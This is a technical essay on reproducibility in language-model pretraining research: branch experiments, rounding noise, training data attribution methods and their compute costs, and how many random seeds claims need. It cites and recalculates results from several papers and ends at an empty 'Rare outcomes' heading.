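Two branches with the same starting state and data can end up with different weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In a common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048, so (2,048 + 1) + 1 gives 2,048, while 2,048 + (1 + 1) gives 2,050. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, especially when many processors share the work, and training can amplify the resulting differences. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results from repeated runs of the same segment, which they attributed to splitting the work between processors.

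The controls in their multiple-choice experiments show how much this can matter. The team chose the learned questions because one run answered all of them correctly, but identical repeats averaged only 78% to 90% on them. The selected run answered none of the unlearned questions correctly, while the repeats got 12% to 21% of them right.

Without new control branches, the team would have greatly overestimated some effects. Removing documents from training left the 7-billion-parameter model with 65.3% accuracy on OpenBookQA, which is 34.7 points below the run used to select the questions but only 12.7 points below the average control. These questions probably exaggerate the drift in the model as a whole, because the run used to select them had only just learned them and many were likely close to the boundary between right and wrong. But experiments on recently learned facts have to use questions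 like these.

Detecting a small effect requires repeated branches as well as a control. When the team removed the documents that DPR found for MMLU, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 86.0%. The standard deviations over three runs were 0.8 and 2.8 points, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points (calculated). The 3.8-point drop is suggestive but could still be due to chance.

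Repeated branches measure only the noise that arises after the branching point. They all share the same initial weights and early training, so they can't show whether the effect would occur in a model trained with another seed.

Researchers can also test whether two branches have settled into different solutions. They mix the weights of the two models in various proportions and measure the loss of each mixture:

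barrier = max over α of [L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights, L is the loss, and α runs from 0 to 1. If the barrier is close to zero, the two models have linear mode connectivity, and the noise since the branching point has probably not led them to very different solutions. A high barrier means the noise may have done so.

Running pairs of unchanged branches from several checkpoints would show when a run stops being sensitive to this kind of noise. Most of the compute goes into training the branches, which have to run long enough for any separation to appear. The test itself, which measures the two models and nine mixtures on one million tokens, takes about five minutes on one A100 for Pythia-1.4B (calculated).

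### What a branch can't test

A branch can test only changes made after it starts. Pythia's pronoun experiment shows that changing pronouns in the last 7% of the training data can shift a model's measured bias. It doesn't show how biased the model would have been if the pronouns had been changed throughout the corpus, or whether early training had already made some of the bias permanent. A change that has no effect late in training might still have had one earlier.

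Some changes early in training have lasting effects. In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 1.485 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, but rearranged the data for one of them. That model started with 1.2 billion tokens of text chosen to help it learn to find and reuse information from earlier in a passage, then trained normally. It reached the other model's final validation performance after 82 billion tokens and was still ahead at 100 billion.

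A branch near the end of training couldn't have revealed this effect. Creating the difference takes only the first 1.2 billion tokens, which would take about 30 A100-hours by the 6ND rule and at Pythia-1B's training speed. Finding out whether it lasts takes almost a complete run, and each complete run would take about 2,500 A100-hours. The comparison up to 100 billion tokens appears to include only one run of each kind, although Chen and colleagues also found an advantage in three independent runs of 3 billion tokens.

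Other effects may fade as training continues. Nadkarni and colleagues tested their models immediately after the altered segment and caution that the results may not apply to the fully trained model. A model that failed to learn a fact by step 2,500 might learn it from later documents, and one that learned a fact early might forget it. Researchers can test whether an effect lasts by continuing both branches on the same original data. For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, continuing from step 2,500 to step 10,000 would take about 79 H100-hours per branch, 15 times as much as the 500-step branch.

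The result also depends on where the branch starts in the learning-rate schedule. When the Pythia team started swapping pronouns 21% before the end of training, the learning rate was about 19% of its peak. When they started 7% before the end, it was about 11% (both calculated). The longer branch therefore had more altered data and larger updates. A batch seen near the peak can move the weights further, but later training then has more time to undo its effect. To find out when a model is most sensitive to a certain kind of data, researchers would have to make the same change for the same number of steps at several points in the run, then train each branch for equally long afterwards.

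## Why does data attribution need retraining, and how much?

Nadkarni and colleagues searched for names and keywords to guess which documents a model had learned a fact from, then removed those documents. Training data attribution instead tries to calculate from the model itself how much each training document affected a particular output, and gives each document a score. Some attribution methods need no new training runs, but only retraining can show whether their scores are right.

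### What attribution tries to predict

Take a query q, such as completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and a subset S of the training documents. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, define the ideal score as

effect of S on q = L_q(model trained without S) − L_q(model trained on all the data)

where L_q is the loss on the answer and both models go through the same training procedure. If the loss rises from 0.5 to 1.2 without S, the effect is 0.7, and the probability of "Paris" falls from 61% to 30%.

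Measuring this directly requires retraining the model once for each subset. Pythia's training data contain about 146 million sequences, so retraining Pythia-1B without each sequence would take about 146 million runs of 4,830 A100-hours each. Subsets of more than one sequence would require additional runs.

Each subset also needs several seeds, because the loss on a query varies between runs on identical data. Suppose it varies with a standard deviation of 0.02, and removing S raises the average loss by 0.01. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.005, half the effect, would take 32 runs with S and 32 without it.

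Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, divide the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

error = (prediction − average result over seeds)² + variance between seeds

A better attribution method can reduce only the first part. The variance between seeds doesn't depend on which data the researcher removes, so no method can predict it.

Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the variance by asking how one specific model would have turned out if it had been trained without S but with the same initial weights and data order. This requires training to give the same result every time, and rounding differences between processors can prevent that, as the previous section showed.

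### What each method costs

Datamodels are the closest to brute force. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record each model's loss on the query, and fit a linear regression that predicts the loss from which documents were included. Each document's coefficient is its score. The regression needs thousands of retrained models because it has one coefficient per document, but the same models can be used for any number of queries.

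Influence functions need only one trained model. They estimate how much a small increase in the weight of document d would reduce the loss on q:

score(d, q) = ∇L_qᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_d

The gradient ∇L_d gives the direction in which d pushes the weights. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse accounts for the weights moving less in directions where the loss curves steeply. Pythia-1B's Hessian has about 10¹⁸ entries, which would fill two million terabytes at 16-bit precision. Practical versions such as EK-FAC therefore approximate it separately for each layer. Tailor and colleagues point out that the derivation also assumes that training has fully converged, which is unrealistic.

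TRAK treats the trained network as a linear model whose inputs are the network's gradients. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shrinks a billion numbers to a few hundred or a few thousand while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. It then averages the attribution scores over a few separately trained models to reduce the noise from any single model.

TracIn follows the original run through its checkpoints:

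score(d, q) = Σ_c η_c ∇L_d(θ_c) · ∇L_q(θ_c)

Here θ_c are the weights at checkpoint c and η_c is the learning rate. A training step on d lowers the loss on q if the two gradients point in similar directions, and TracIn adds up these estimated reductions. This method works well with public checkpoint suites. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses a similar checkpoint-based estimate to study Pythia without retraining. The formula describes plain gradient descent, but Pythia was trained with Adam. A related method, LESS, corrects for Adam but needs the optimizer state to do so.

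MAGIC replaces these approximations with an exact derivative. It differentiates the final loss on q with respect to the weight of each training document, working back through every update in the training run. *GUILD* (2026) explains that a naive version would save the model after every step, which takes too much storage for a large model. MAGIC instead uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which stores far fewer states and recomputes the rest. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports such calculations for models with up to 2 billion parameters.

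MAGIC needs one replay for each query, and a replay takes about as much compute as training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses fewer replays than queries by replaying weighted combinations of queries. Differentiation is linear, so replaying a combination gives the same weighted combination of the individual queries' scores. The method adds a forward pass of differentiation to each replay and estimates the scores for every query from the results. Its estimates were better than those of existing alternatives on an image classifier and a 92-million-parameter language model.

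Bayesian influence functions avoid the Hessian in another way. They consider many sets of weights near the trained ones, with a higher probability for sets that fit the training data better. Giving document d slightly more weight shifts these probabilities, and the average loss on q then falls in proportion to

Cov(L_d, L_q)

the covariance of the two losses across the sampled weights. If weights that do badly on d also tend to do badly on q, the document probably helps with the query. Researchers draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a form of gradient descent with added noise, and run the model on every document at every draw. The method of Tailor and colleagues is also Bayesian but draws no such samples. It approximates the network with a Gaussian process and scores a subset by how much more uncertain the prediction becomes without it.

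The table gives the calculated compute for scoring all 146 million sequences in Pythia-1B's training data. By the 6ND rule, a gradient pass over the data takes as much compute as training, and a forward pass alone takes a third as much.

| Method | Main computation | A100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Datamodels, 1,000 subsets | 1,000 training runs at full length | 4.8 million |
| Bayesian influence functions, 500 draws | 500 forward passes over the data | 805,000 |
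| MAGIC, 100 queries | 100 replays | 483,000 |
| TRAK, five models | 4 new training runs, 5 gradient passes | 43,000 |
| TracIn, five checkpoints | 5 gradient passes | 24,000 |
| Influence functions | 1 gradient pass, plus the Hessian approximation | Over 4,830 |

Even the methods that need no new models can therefore take as much compute as training one. Researchers can reduce the compute by using only some layers, or by first searching for likely documents and scoring only those. With 10,000 candidate sequences, the gradient pass takes about 20 minutes and the 500 forward passes about 55 hours. But the search may miss documents that share no words or obvious subject with the query, and finding such documents is one of the main reasons to use attribution instead of a search engine.

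### The linear datamodeling score

The standard test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers choose random subsets of the training data, use the method to predict the effect of removing each one, and retrain without it to measure the actual effect. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual effects, which compares only their rankings. It is 1 if the rankings match perfectly and about 0 if the predictions are no better than chance.

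Suppose a method scores documents A, B, C and D at 0.30, 0.20, 0.05 and −0.10, where each score is the predicted rise in loss if that document is missing. The predicted rise for a missing pair is the sum of its two scores. The "actual" values here are invented.

| Removed | Predicted rise | Rank | Actual rise | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 1 | 0.42 | 1 | 0 |
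| A and C | 0.35 | 2 | 0.20 | 4 | −2 |
| B and C | 0.25 | 3 | 0.31 | 2 | 1 |
| A and D | 0.20 | 4 | 0.24 | 3 | 1 |
| C and D | −0.05 | 5 | 0.02 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so for n = 5 subsets

LDS = 1 − 6 × 6 / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7

Suppose another seed gives 0.27 for A and C and 0.19 for A and D. The LDS rises to 0.9, although the attribution method hasn't changed.

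Five subsets are far too few to test a method reliably. For a method with no predictive power, the standard error of the LDS on one query is about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.14 with 50 subsets and 0.05 with 400. Averaging over many queries reduces this error, but by less than it would if the queries didn't all share the same retrained models. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) say in *DATE-LM* that the LDS requires hundreds of retrained models and is infeasible beyond smaller language models.

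Seed noise also limits the maximum score. If it has the same variance as the real differences between subsets, even perfect predictions of the average result would have a Pearson correlation of only about 0.71 with single runs. Averaging the results of three models per subset raises this limit to 0.87.

This makes scores from different kinds of test hard to compare. Ilyas and Engstrom report an LDS of 0.96 for MAGIC on a small image classifier and 0.97 on instruction tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. Existing methods reached about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than chance on Gemma. MAGIC's scores come from runs with fixed randomness and subsets of a random 1% of the data, so they don't show that MAGIC could predict the result of a run with a new seed equally well. MAGIC also requires a smooth training procedure, in which small changes in the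 data weights have a predictable effect. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard procedures aren't smooth, although researchers can often modify them.

### How researchers keep the tests affordable

One option is to test attribution on a very small language model. *GRASP* (Min, Chen and Li, 2026) used a 50-million-parameter model and a pool of 10 billion tokens of web text. If each run processed 10 billion tokens, it would take 8.3 A100-hours at the FLOP per second that Pythia-1B's training achieved on each GPU, though models this small usually run less efficiently.

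Their method, also called GRASP, addresses a weakness in most attribution scores. The other methods usually score a subset by adding up the scores of its documents, as in the example above. But if two documents say the same thing, having both is worth less than twice as much as having one. GRASP therefore subtracts a penalty:

value of S = Σ score(d) − λ‖Σ u_d‖²

Here u_d is the vector by which document d pushes the model, both sums run over the documents in S, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The squared length of the summed vectors is 4‖u‖² for two identical documents, compared with 2‖u‖² for two documents whose vectors are orthogonal and have the same length ‖u‖.

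GRASP is also fast. It approximates each document's gradient using only the output head, which requires just the final hidden state and the prediction error, both available after a forward pass. Preparing the scores took 0.27 days, compared with 2.2 days for TRAK or TracIn.

| Method | Average LDS on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 0.051 |
| TRAK | 0.118 |
| TracIn | 0.174 |
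| GRASP | 0.361 |

The penalty accounts for most of GRASP's advantage, since without it the average is only 0.086. GRASP still needs some retraining, because Min and colleagues set the strength of its components using retrained subsets from development tasks. When they used only a logical reasoning task for this, the LDS on SciQ, a set of science questions, was 0.33, compared with 0.42 when they used SciQ itself.

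The GRASP paper measures retraining noise by training models with three different seeds on each of 30 of its 50 SciQ subsets. GRASP's linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.414 with a standard deviation of 0.046, while the best competing method, TRAK, scored 0.235 with a standard deviation of 0.041. GRASP's lead is therefore unlikely to come from the seeds of the retrained models. But the predictions stayed fixed, so this doesn't test how much GRASP's scores would change if it started from a different reference model.

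These 90 runs would take about 750 A100-hours by the estimate above. Repeating them with Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model would take three million A100-hours, or about $8.9 million at the price derived earlier.

Fine-tuning is another way to reduce the compute needed. Jiao and colleagues designed DATE-LM, a benchmark for attribution methods, around practical tasks instead of the LDS. For one task, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and fine-tuned models on the mixture using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They then removed the 30 examples that a method ranked highest and fine-tuned again. Each run took about 4 GPU-hours on an Nvidia A6000 for a model with about 1 billion parameters and 24 for one with 8 billion. Attribution can take as long as a fine-tuning run. For Pythia-1B, EK-FAC took 4 A6000-hours, while a simple comparison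 of gradients took half an hour.

The table shows the percentage of unsafe requests that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model fully complied with. Rep-Sim is a baseline that compares the model's internal representations of two texts and doesn't estimate influence.

| Fine-tuning data | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and unsafe examples | 40.7 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
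| Without the top 30 from LESS | 22.7 | 72.0 | 55.3 |
| Without the top 30 from Rep-Sim | 29.3 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Harmless examples only | 32.0 | 62.0 | 56.0 |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that removing the examples LESS identified improved safety the most. The results favor LESS, but they are noisy. On ToxicChat, removing 30 examples gave a safer model than removing all 97 unsafe ones. On JailbreakBench, removing Rep-Sim's top 30 examples made the model less safe than removing nothing, even though Rep-Sim had ranked the unsafe examples almost perfectly. Each score averages five rounds of answers from a single training run, and judging from the percentages, each benchmark seems to have only 10 to 30 test prompts. Repeating each fine-tuning run with a few seeds would show how much of this is due to chance.

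Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned models on false statements, such as that an Italian cheese comes from Canada. They chose test questions to which the model consistently gave the false answer, removed the ten highest-ranked training examples for each false fact, and fine-tuned again. The 8-billion-parameter model then gave the false answer 1% of the time when they had ranked examples by comparing gradient directions, and 27% of the time when they had used BM25. They list no control with random examples removed. Since they had selected questions that one model consistently got wrong, some of the drop might have occurred anyway, as it did in the branching experiments.

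For pretraining, DATE-LM tests only a final stage, in which a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters trains for 200 steps with a falling learning rate. Researchers select a tenth of a pool of one million text sequences, train the model on it, and test the model on seven benchmarks. One run takes 12 GPU-hours on Nvidia L40S chips, but selecting the data by gradient similarity took about 80. Starting from the later of two checkpoints, the model trained on that selection averaged 50.26%, compared with 49.83% for random data and 50.63% for data chosen by a simple classifier that picks educational text. Repeated runs differed by less than about 0.1 points, so the classifier's lead is probably real, and the classifier needed almost no compute.

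Researchers can also remove a whole type of text at once. *Under the Influence* (2026) compares a model trained on a full corpus with one trained after filtering out a linguistic phenomenon. Queries that only the full model has learned make good test cases, because their answers must depend on the removed text. This test needs one additional model per phenomenon instead of hundreds. It can show whether influence functions rank the right type of text highly, but not whether they put the individual documents in the right order.

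### Do the results apply to models nobody can retrain?

Researchers test data attribution methods on small or fine-tuned models but want to use them on large pretrained models, where the same tests would take too much compute. No LDS experiment has settled whether the test results carry over to those larger models.

There are some reasons for optimism. The same formulas apply to models of any size, and MAGIC's results suggest that linear prediction works in quite different networks. Its near-perfect scores imply that other methods fail mainly because they approximate the derivative badly, a problem researchers can work on. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* found broadly consistent patterns across Pythia models with different sizes, initial weights and data orders. This consistency makes the estimates more credible, though they could still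 be wrong about what retraining would do.

GRASP also has some indirect support at a larger scale. Min and colleagues used it to choose training data for a 1-billion-parameter model with a budget of 25 billion tokens. The model's loss on new web text was 2.942, and it answered 34.0% of SciQ questions correctly, compared with 2.964 and 32.0% with randomly chosen data. Min and colleagues say that this doesn't test the accuracy of GRASP's predictions in the larger model.

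The evidence against relying on this transfer is stronger. Accuracy can change a great deal even across the model sizes that researchers can test. In DATE-LM's test on facts, comparing gradients by their dot product recovered 47% of the relevant examples among its top 50 in both 1-billion-parameter models, but only 23% in the 8-billion-parameter one. EK-FAC was too demanding to run on the larger model in this setup. The methods that researchers can apply to very large models may therefore be cruder than the ones they validated.

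Pretraining data also differ from fine-tuning data in that they may state the same fact in dozens of documents, which matters for attribution. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested the effect of this repetition by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, with three seeds for each version of the data. Because the facts were invented, the model could have learned them only from the documents that stated them.

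With one document per fact, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it recovered less than 10% of them, and EK-FAC's recall fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. Keyword search did well throughout, partly because each fact involved distinctive words.

Part of the problem has a simple fix. For a token that the model predicts with probability p, the usual gradient contains the factor 1 − p, so it almost vanishes once the model has learned the token well. The rest of the document can then outweigh the few words that state a fact. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. On a separate benchmark with real retraining, removing the factor improved every method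 they tested, by up to 4.9 times. These results suggest that some failures at scale may be fixable, but also that a method can do well on a simple test despite a serious flaw.

A method that is good at finding documents that state a fact may be worse at finding those that taught it to the model. On an older benchmark of real facts, BM25 put 78% of the supporting documents in its top 50 for Pythia-1B, and LESS only 17%. But when Jiao and colleagues removed each method's top ten examples and retrained, the model still gave the right answer 49% of the time after BM25's removals and 37% after those of LESS. Retraining matters most as a test for large models, but researchers without the compute to retrain them can only test whether a method finds the supporting documents.

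Even in GRASP's own 50-million-parameter setting, an LDS of 0.36 means that the predicted ranking explains about 13% of the variation in the actual one. Such a score can help choose which documents to examine, but it is weak evidence that a particular document caused a particular behaviour. A fairer test for a large model is to remove the highest-ranked documents in one stretch of training and repeat only that stretch. For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the test could compare four conditions: removing the top documents from an attribution method, removing the top documents from BM25, removing an equal number of random documents, and removing nothing. Running each condition three times for 500 steps would take about 63 H100-hours in total.

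## How many random seeds does a claim need?

Researchers need complete training runs with different seeds to find out whether a result would recur in a newly trained model. The number of seeds depends on the claim. Three can be enough to confirm a large average effect, but researchers need 29 to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one run in ten.

### What a seed changes

In Pythia's training code, a new seed changes the initial weights, the order of the data and the training sequences themselves. The code shuffles the documents, then packs them by joining them together and cutting the result into sequences of equal length. With another seed, a document follows different text and may be cut at a different point. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the term "batch composition" instead of "data order".

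Some programs don't apply the seed to every random choice. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, reports standard deviations of 0.001 to 0.011 over three seeds. But the seed didn't control how the data was shuffled, so all three runs used the same batches in the same order. The paper therefore calls its figures a lower bound on the full variation.

To separate the two factors, researchers can train every combination of, for example, three sets of initial weights and three data orders. Each model's score then has four parts:

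score = average + effect of initial weights + effect of data order + remainder

The remainder includes rounding noise and any interaction between the two factors. Separating the noise from the interaction requires repeating some combinations. For Pythia-160M, the nine runs without repeats would take about 9,300 A100-hours (calculated).

### The mislabelled Pythia variants

A design that takes less compute changes either the initial weights or the data order and keeps the other as it was in an existing model. The PolyPythias release includes six 160-million-parameter models for this purpose. Three "data-seed" models are meant to have Pythia-160M's initial weights but new data orders, and three "weight-seed" models its data order but new initial weights.

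*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that the weight-seed models don't have new initial weights. Their weights differ from Pythia-160M's at step 0, but at step 1 all the randomly initialized weights match exactly, so something had apparently reset them. The optimizer state still contained a gradient from the discarded weights, so the three models are slightly disturbed copies of Pythia-160M. The data-seed models do share Pythia-160M's initial weights, but their data orders don't match those of the ordinary PolyPythias seeds 1 to 3, although they were supposed to.

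This undermines one earlier result. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* suggested that data order may affect its measurements somewhat more than initialization does, because the weight-seed models gave highly consistent results. Those models all started training from the same weights, so their consistency isn't evidence about initialization. The paper's broader finding, that its patterns are similar across ordinary seeds, doesn't depend on the weight-seed models.

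Researchers can check a release for such errors with very little compute. The embedding table has spare rows that correspond to no token. Training only shrinks these rows, so researchers can still identify the initial weights from the rows' direction at the end of the run. Rows for rare tokens barely change until the token first appears, so researchers can tell data orders apart by which rows have barely changed in the first few checkpoints.

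Tang and colleagues trained new models with the original data order but with initial weights that really were different. They used these models to study subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output acquires one of that model's preferences, even though the output is unrelated to it. In one experiment, a "teacher" model fine-tuned to favour a certain animal generated lists of numbers. The team trained "student" models on these lists and measured how much more likely they became to name the animal. They trained control students on numbers from a model without the preference.

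| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among these (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The transfer doesn't require shared initial weights or a shared data order, though shared initial weights seem to help more than a shared data order. The first conclusion is stronger because a few clear counterexamples are enough to show that something isn't necessary. The ranking is less certain because the thousands of students in the experiment all came from a handful of pretrained models, and fine-tuning the same model many times can't replace pretraining it again with another seed.

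The team also retrained Pythia-160M with its original seed and software version, on eight GPUs instead of 32. Transfer between this copy and the original was only about as strong as between models with different data orders. Another copy, trained with newer software, had a cumulative learning rate about 6% higher because the two software versions implement the learning-rate schedule differently. Researchers who add a new seed to an old suite should therefore rerun an old seed on their own system, or they may mistake hardware or software effects for seed effects.

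The initial weights and the order of the training data can both affect benchmark scores. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy between eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and substantial differences remained when only the initial weights varied. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that both factors contributed to variation in fine-tuning the language model BERT. Researchers who only want to know how much results vary should change both at once, since this takes no more compute than changing one.

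### What PolyPythias found

PolyPythias adds nine new seeds to each of five Pythia sizes, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The 45 new runs have 154 checkpoints each, or about 7,000 in total. With the original runs, each size has ten seeds. All the runs used the same settings and the version of the Pile that still contains duplicates.

The runs developed similarly across seeds and sizes, with most measures beginning to improve around step 1,000. The team calls steps 1,000 to 10,000 the initial learning phase, when information about grammar and meaning becomes readable from the activations. Most benchmark gains came in a "critical" phase between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Probes for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and sentiment, improved along nearly the same path at every size, with an average correlation of 0.99 between sizes.

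Individual answers varied much more. The team measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which two models choose the same answer, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On two sets of science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5 from step 10,000 onward. If the models choose each of four options equally often, p_e is 0.25, and a kappa of 0.5 means that models from two seeds choose the same answer to only 62.5% of questions (calculated). The team suspects that all the models initially favoured the same wrong answers, so the early peak probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge.

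A study of one seed can give a good estimate of a model's average accuracy but still be a poor guide to which questions another seed would get right. This matters for research on individual facts or memorized passages.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared full predictions instead of single answers. They used five PolyPythias seeds per size and measured how far apart two models' next-token probabilities p and q were:

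KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens s, and the result is zero if the predictions are identical.

| Steps | Difference between seeds | What the predictions were like |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost constant | Nearly equal probability for every token |
| 16 to 256 | Fell sharply | Close to overall word frequencies |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rose sharply | Increasingly dependent on context |
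| After 2,000 | Fell slowly, faster in larger models | Still improving |

The models' loss fell throughout, even between steps 256 and 2,000, when models trained from different seeds were becoming less alike. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started. Predictions of common words and function words, such as "the", became similar across seeds, but predictions of rare words ended up further apart than before training.

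Michaelov and colleagues found much closer agreement in their models. From step 80 onward, the log-probabilities that any two models gave to the same words had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when the models had different architectures. The two results are compatible because, as Fehlauer and colleagues point out, a correlation can be close to 1 even if one model is consistently much more confident than the other. Researchers who claim that seeds agree should therefore state which measure they used.

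Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, clearly went wrong. Their loss spiked during training, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on at least one benchmark. No other run showed either sign. The accuracy test alone could miss failures if they were common. If three of ten runs had failed equally badly and the other seven had identical scores, each failure would be only about 1.5 standard deviations below the average (calculated).

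The two runs' weights changed in unusual ways long before their scores fell. Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of the weights to sort checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order, while the two outliers left one state too early and later fell back to an earlier one. This might one day help researchers stop bad runs early, but so far reliable predictions of final performance have needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

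### What extra seeds cost

Based on Pythia's cost table, nine seeds each of the 70-, 160- and 410-million-parameter models would take about 36,700 A100-hours. That is half the time needed for one 12-billion-parameter run, and would cost about $108,000 at the price derived earlier. The two smallest sizes aren't in the table, but if each of their runs took no longer than a 70-million-parameter run, they would add at most 9,200 hours.

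Biderman and colleagues called extra seeds "ruinously expensive" and estimated that 25 seeds would cost $10 million, but most of that would have gone to the largest models. Training 25 seeds of only the three small sizes above would cost about $300,000 at the same price per A100-hour.

Other groups had already trained models with several seeds. The Mistral project, which is unrelated to the company of that name, released ten GPT-2 runs in 2021. In 2022, Sellam and colleagues released MultiBERTs, 25 versions of BERT. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with the Llama-2-7B architecture but haven't released them. Each run used 210 billion tokens, so the ten would have taken about 235,000 A100-hours at the training speed of the similarly sized Pythia-6.9B (calculated).

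A newer release is Parc, which Michaelov and colleagues trained for their 2025 study. It contains six seeds each of a transformer and two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. For a given seed, all three architectures saw the same text in the same order, so researchers can compare them on identical data. Each run is short, at 2.1 billion tokens, and would take about seven A100-hours at Pythia-160M's training speed.

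| Release | Parameters | Runs | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral GPT-2 (2021) | 124M, 355M | 5 per size | 600 per run |
| MultiBERTs (2022) | BERT-base | 25 | Final only, plus 28 earlier ones for five runs |
| Llama-2-7B runs (2024) | 7B | 10 | 21 analysed, none public |
| PolyPythias (2025) | 14M to 410M | 10 per size, including the originals | 154 per run |
| Parc (2025) | 130M to 169M | 6 per architecture | 73 per run |

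For most of these models, a new study needs compute only for measurements. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), for example, tracked attention in nine 14-million-parameter PolyPythias seeds across all 154 checkpoints.

### Average effects

To tell whether a change to the data or training method helps on average, researchers need enough seeds to distinguish its effect from the normal variation between runs. The table shows how many seeds give a standard two-group comparison an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level (calculated).

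| Size of the effect | Seeds per group |
|---|---|
| Half the standard deviation between seeds | 64 |
| Equal to the standard deviation | 17 |
| Twice the standard deviation | 6 |

Large effects therefore need few seeds. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web text, with five 400-million-parameter models for each. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, a gap of more than three standard deviations, and the worst model in the better group beat the best in the other. If the cleaning method made no difference, two groups of five would separate this completely less than 1% of the time (calculated). The paper's main results use one run per method, and those runs overstated the gap by 14%. It tested multiple seeds only at its smallest model size, so the spread in its larger models is unknown.

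Researchers can often manage with fewer seeds by giving the changed and unchanged models the same initial weights and data order, then comparing them in pairs. If the scores in a pair have correlation ρ and each varies with standard deviation σ, the variance of their difference is

2σ²(1 − ρ)

so pairing helps most when a seed affects both models in the same way.

Yamaguchi and colleagues compared runs in this way for one of their 3-billion-parameter configurations. In each benchmark category, training first on artificial sequences had an effect in the same direction with all three seeds, and the gains on the HellaSwag and LAMBADA benchmarks were large every time. A consistent direction is weak evidence by itself, because a method with no effect would produce three results in the same direction one time in four, so the size of the effect matters too. On a test of repeating earlier text word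 for word, the average improved, but one seed got worse. That average gain is at most 1.4 standard errors from zero (calculated), so those three seeds can't show that the effect is real.

### How much runs vary

Estimating the variation itself takes more seeds than most papers use. If scores follow a normal distribution and n runs have a standard deviation of s, the 95% interval for the true value runs from

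s√((n − 1)/χ²₀.₉₇₅) to s√((n − 1)/χ²₀.₀₂₅)

where the χ² values are quantiles of the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

| Seeds | 95% interval for the true standard deviation | A100-hours for Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52s to 6.3s | 7,620 |
| 5 | 0.60s to 2.9s | 12,700 |
| 10 | 0.69s to 1.83s | 25,400 |
| 30 | 0.80s to 1.34s | 76,200 |

With three seeds, the true spread could be six times the measured one. Even this range is too narrow if a few runs fail badly, as happened at 410 million parameters, because the scores then don't follow a normal distribution.

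Comparing the variation in two groups is harder still. With ten seeds per group, the measured standard deviations have to differ by a factor of about two to be significantly different, and with five, by a factor of 3.1 (calculated). *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model over five runs per condition. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. These figures suggest that either source alone can produce most of the variation, but they are far too close to show which matters more.

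Instead of training more seeds, researchers can measure how much a score fluctuates between the last few checkpoints of one run, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes. This requires no new training and can identify unreliable benchmarks, but it can't show whether the whole run was an outlier.

### Rare outcomes

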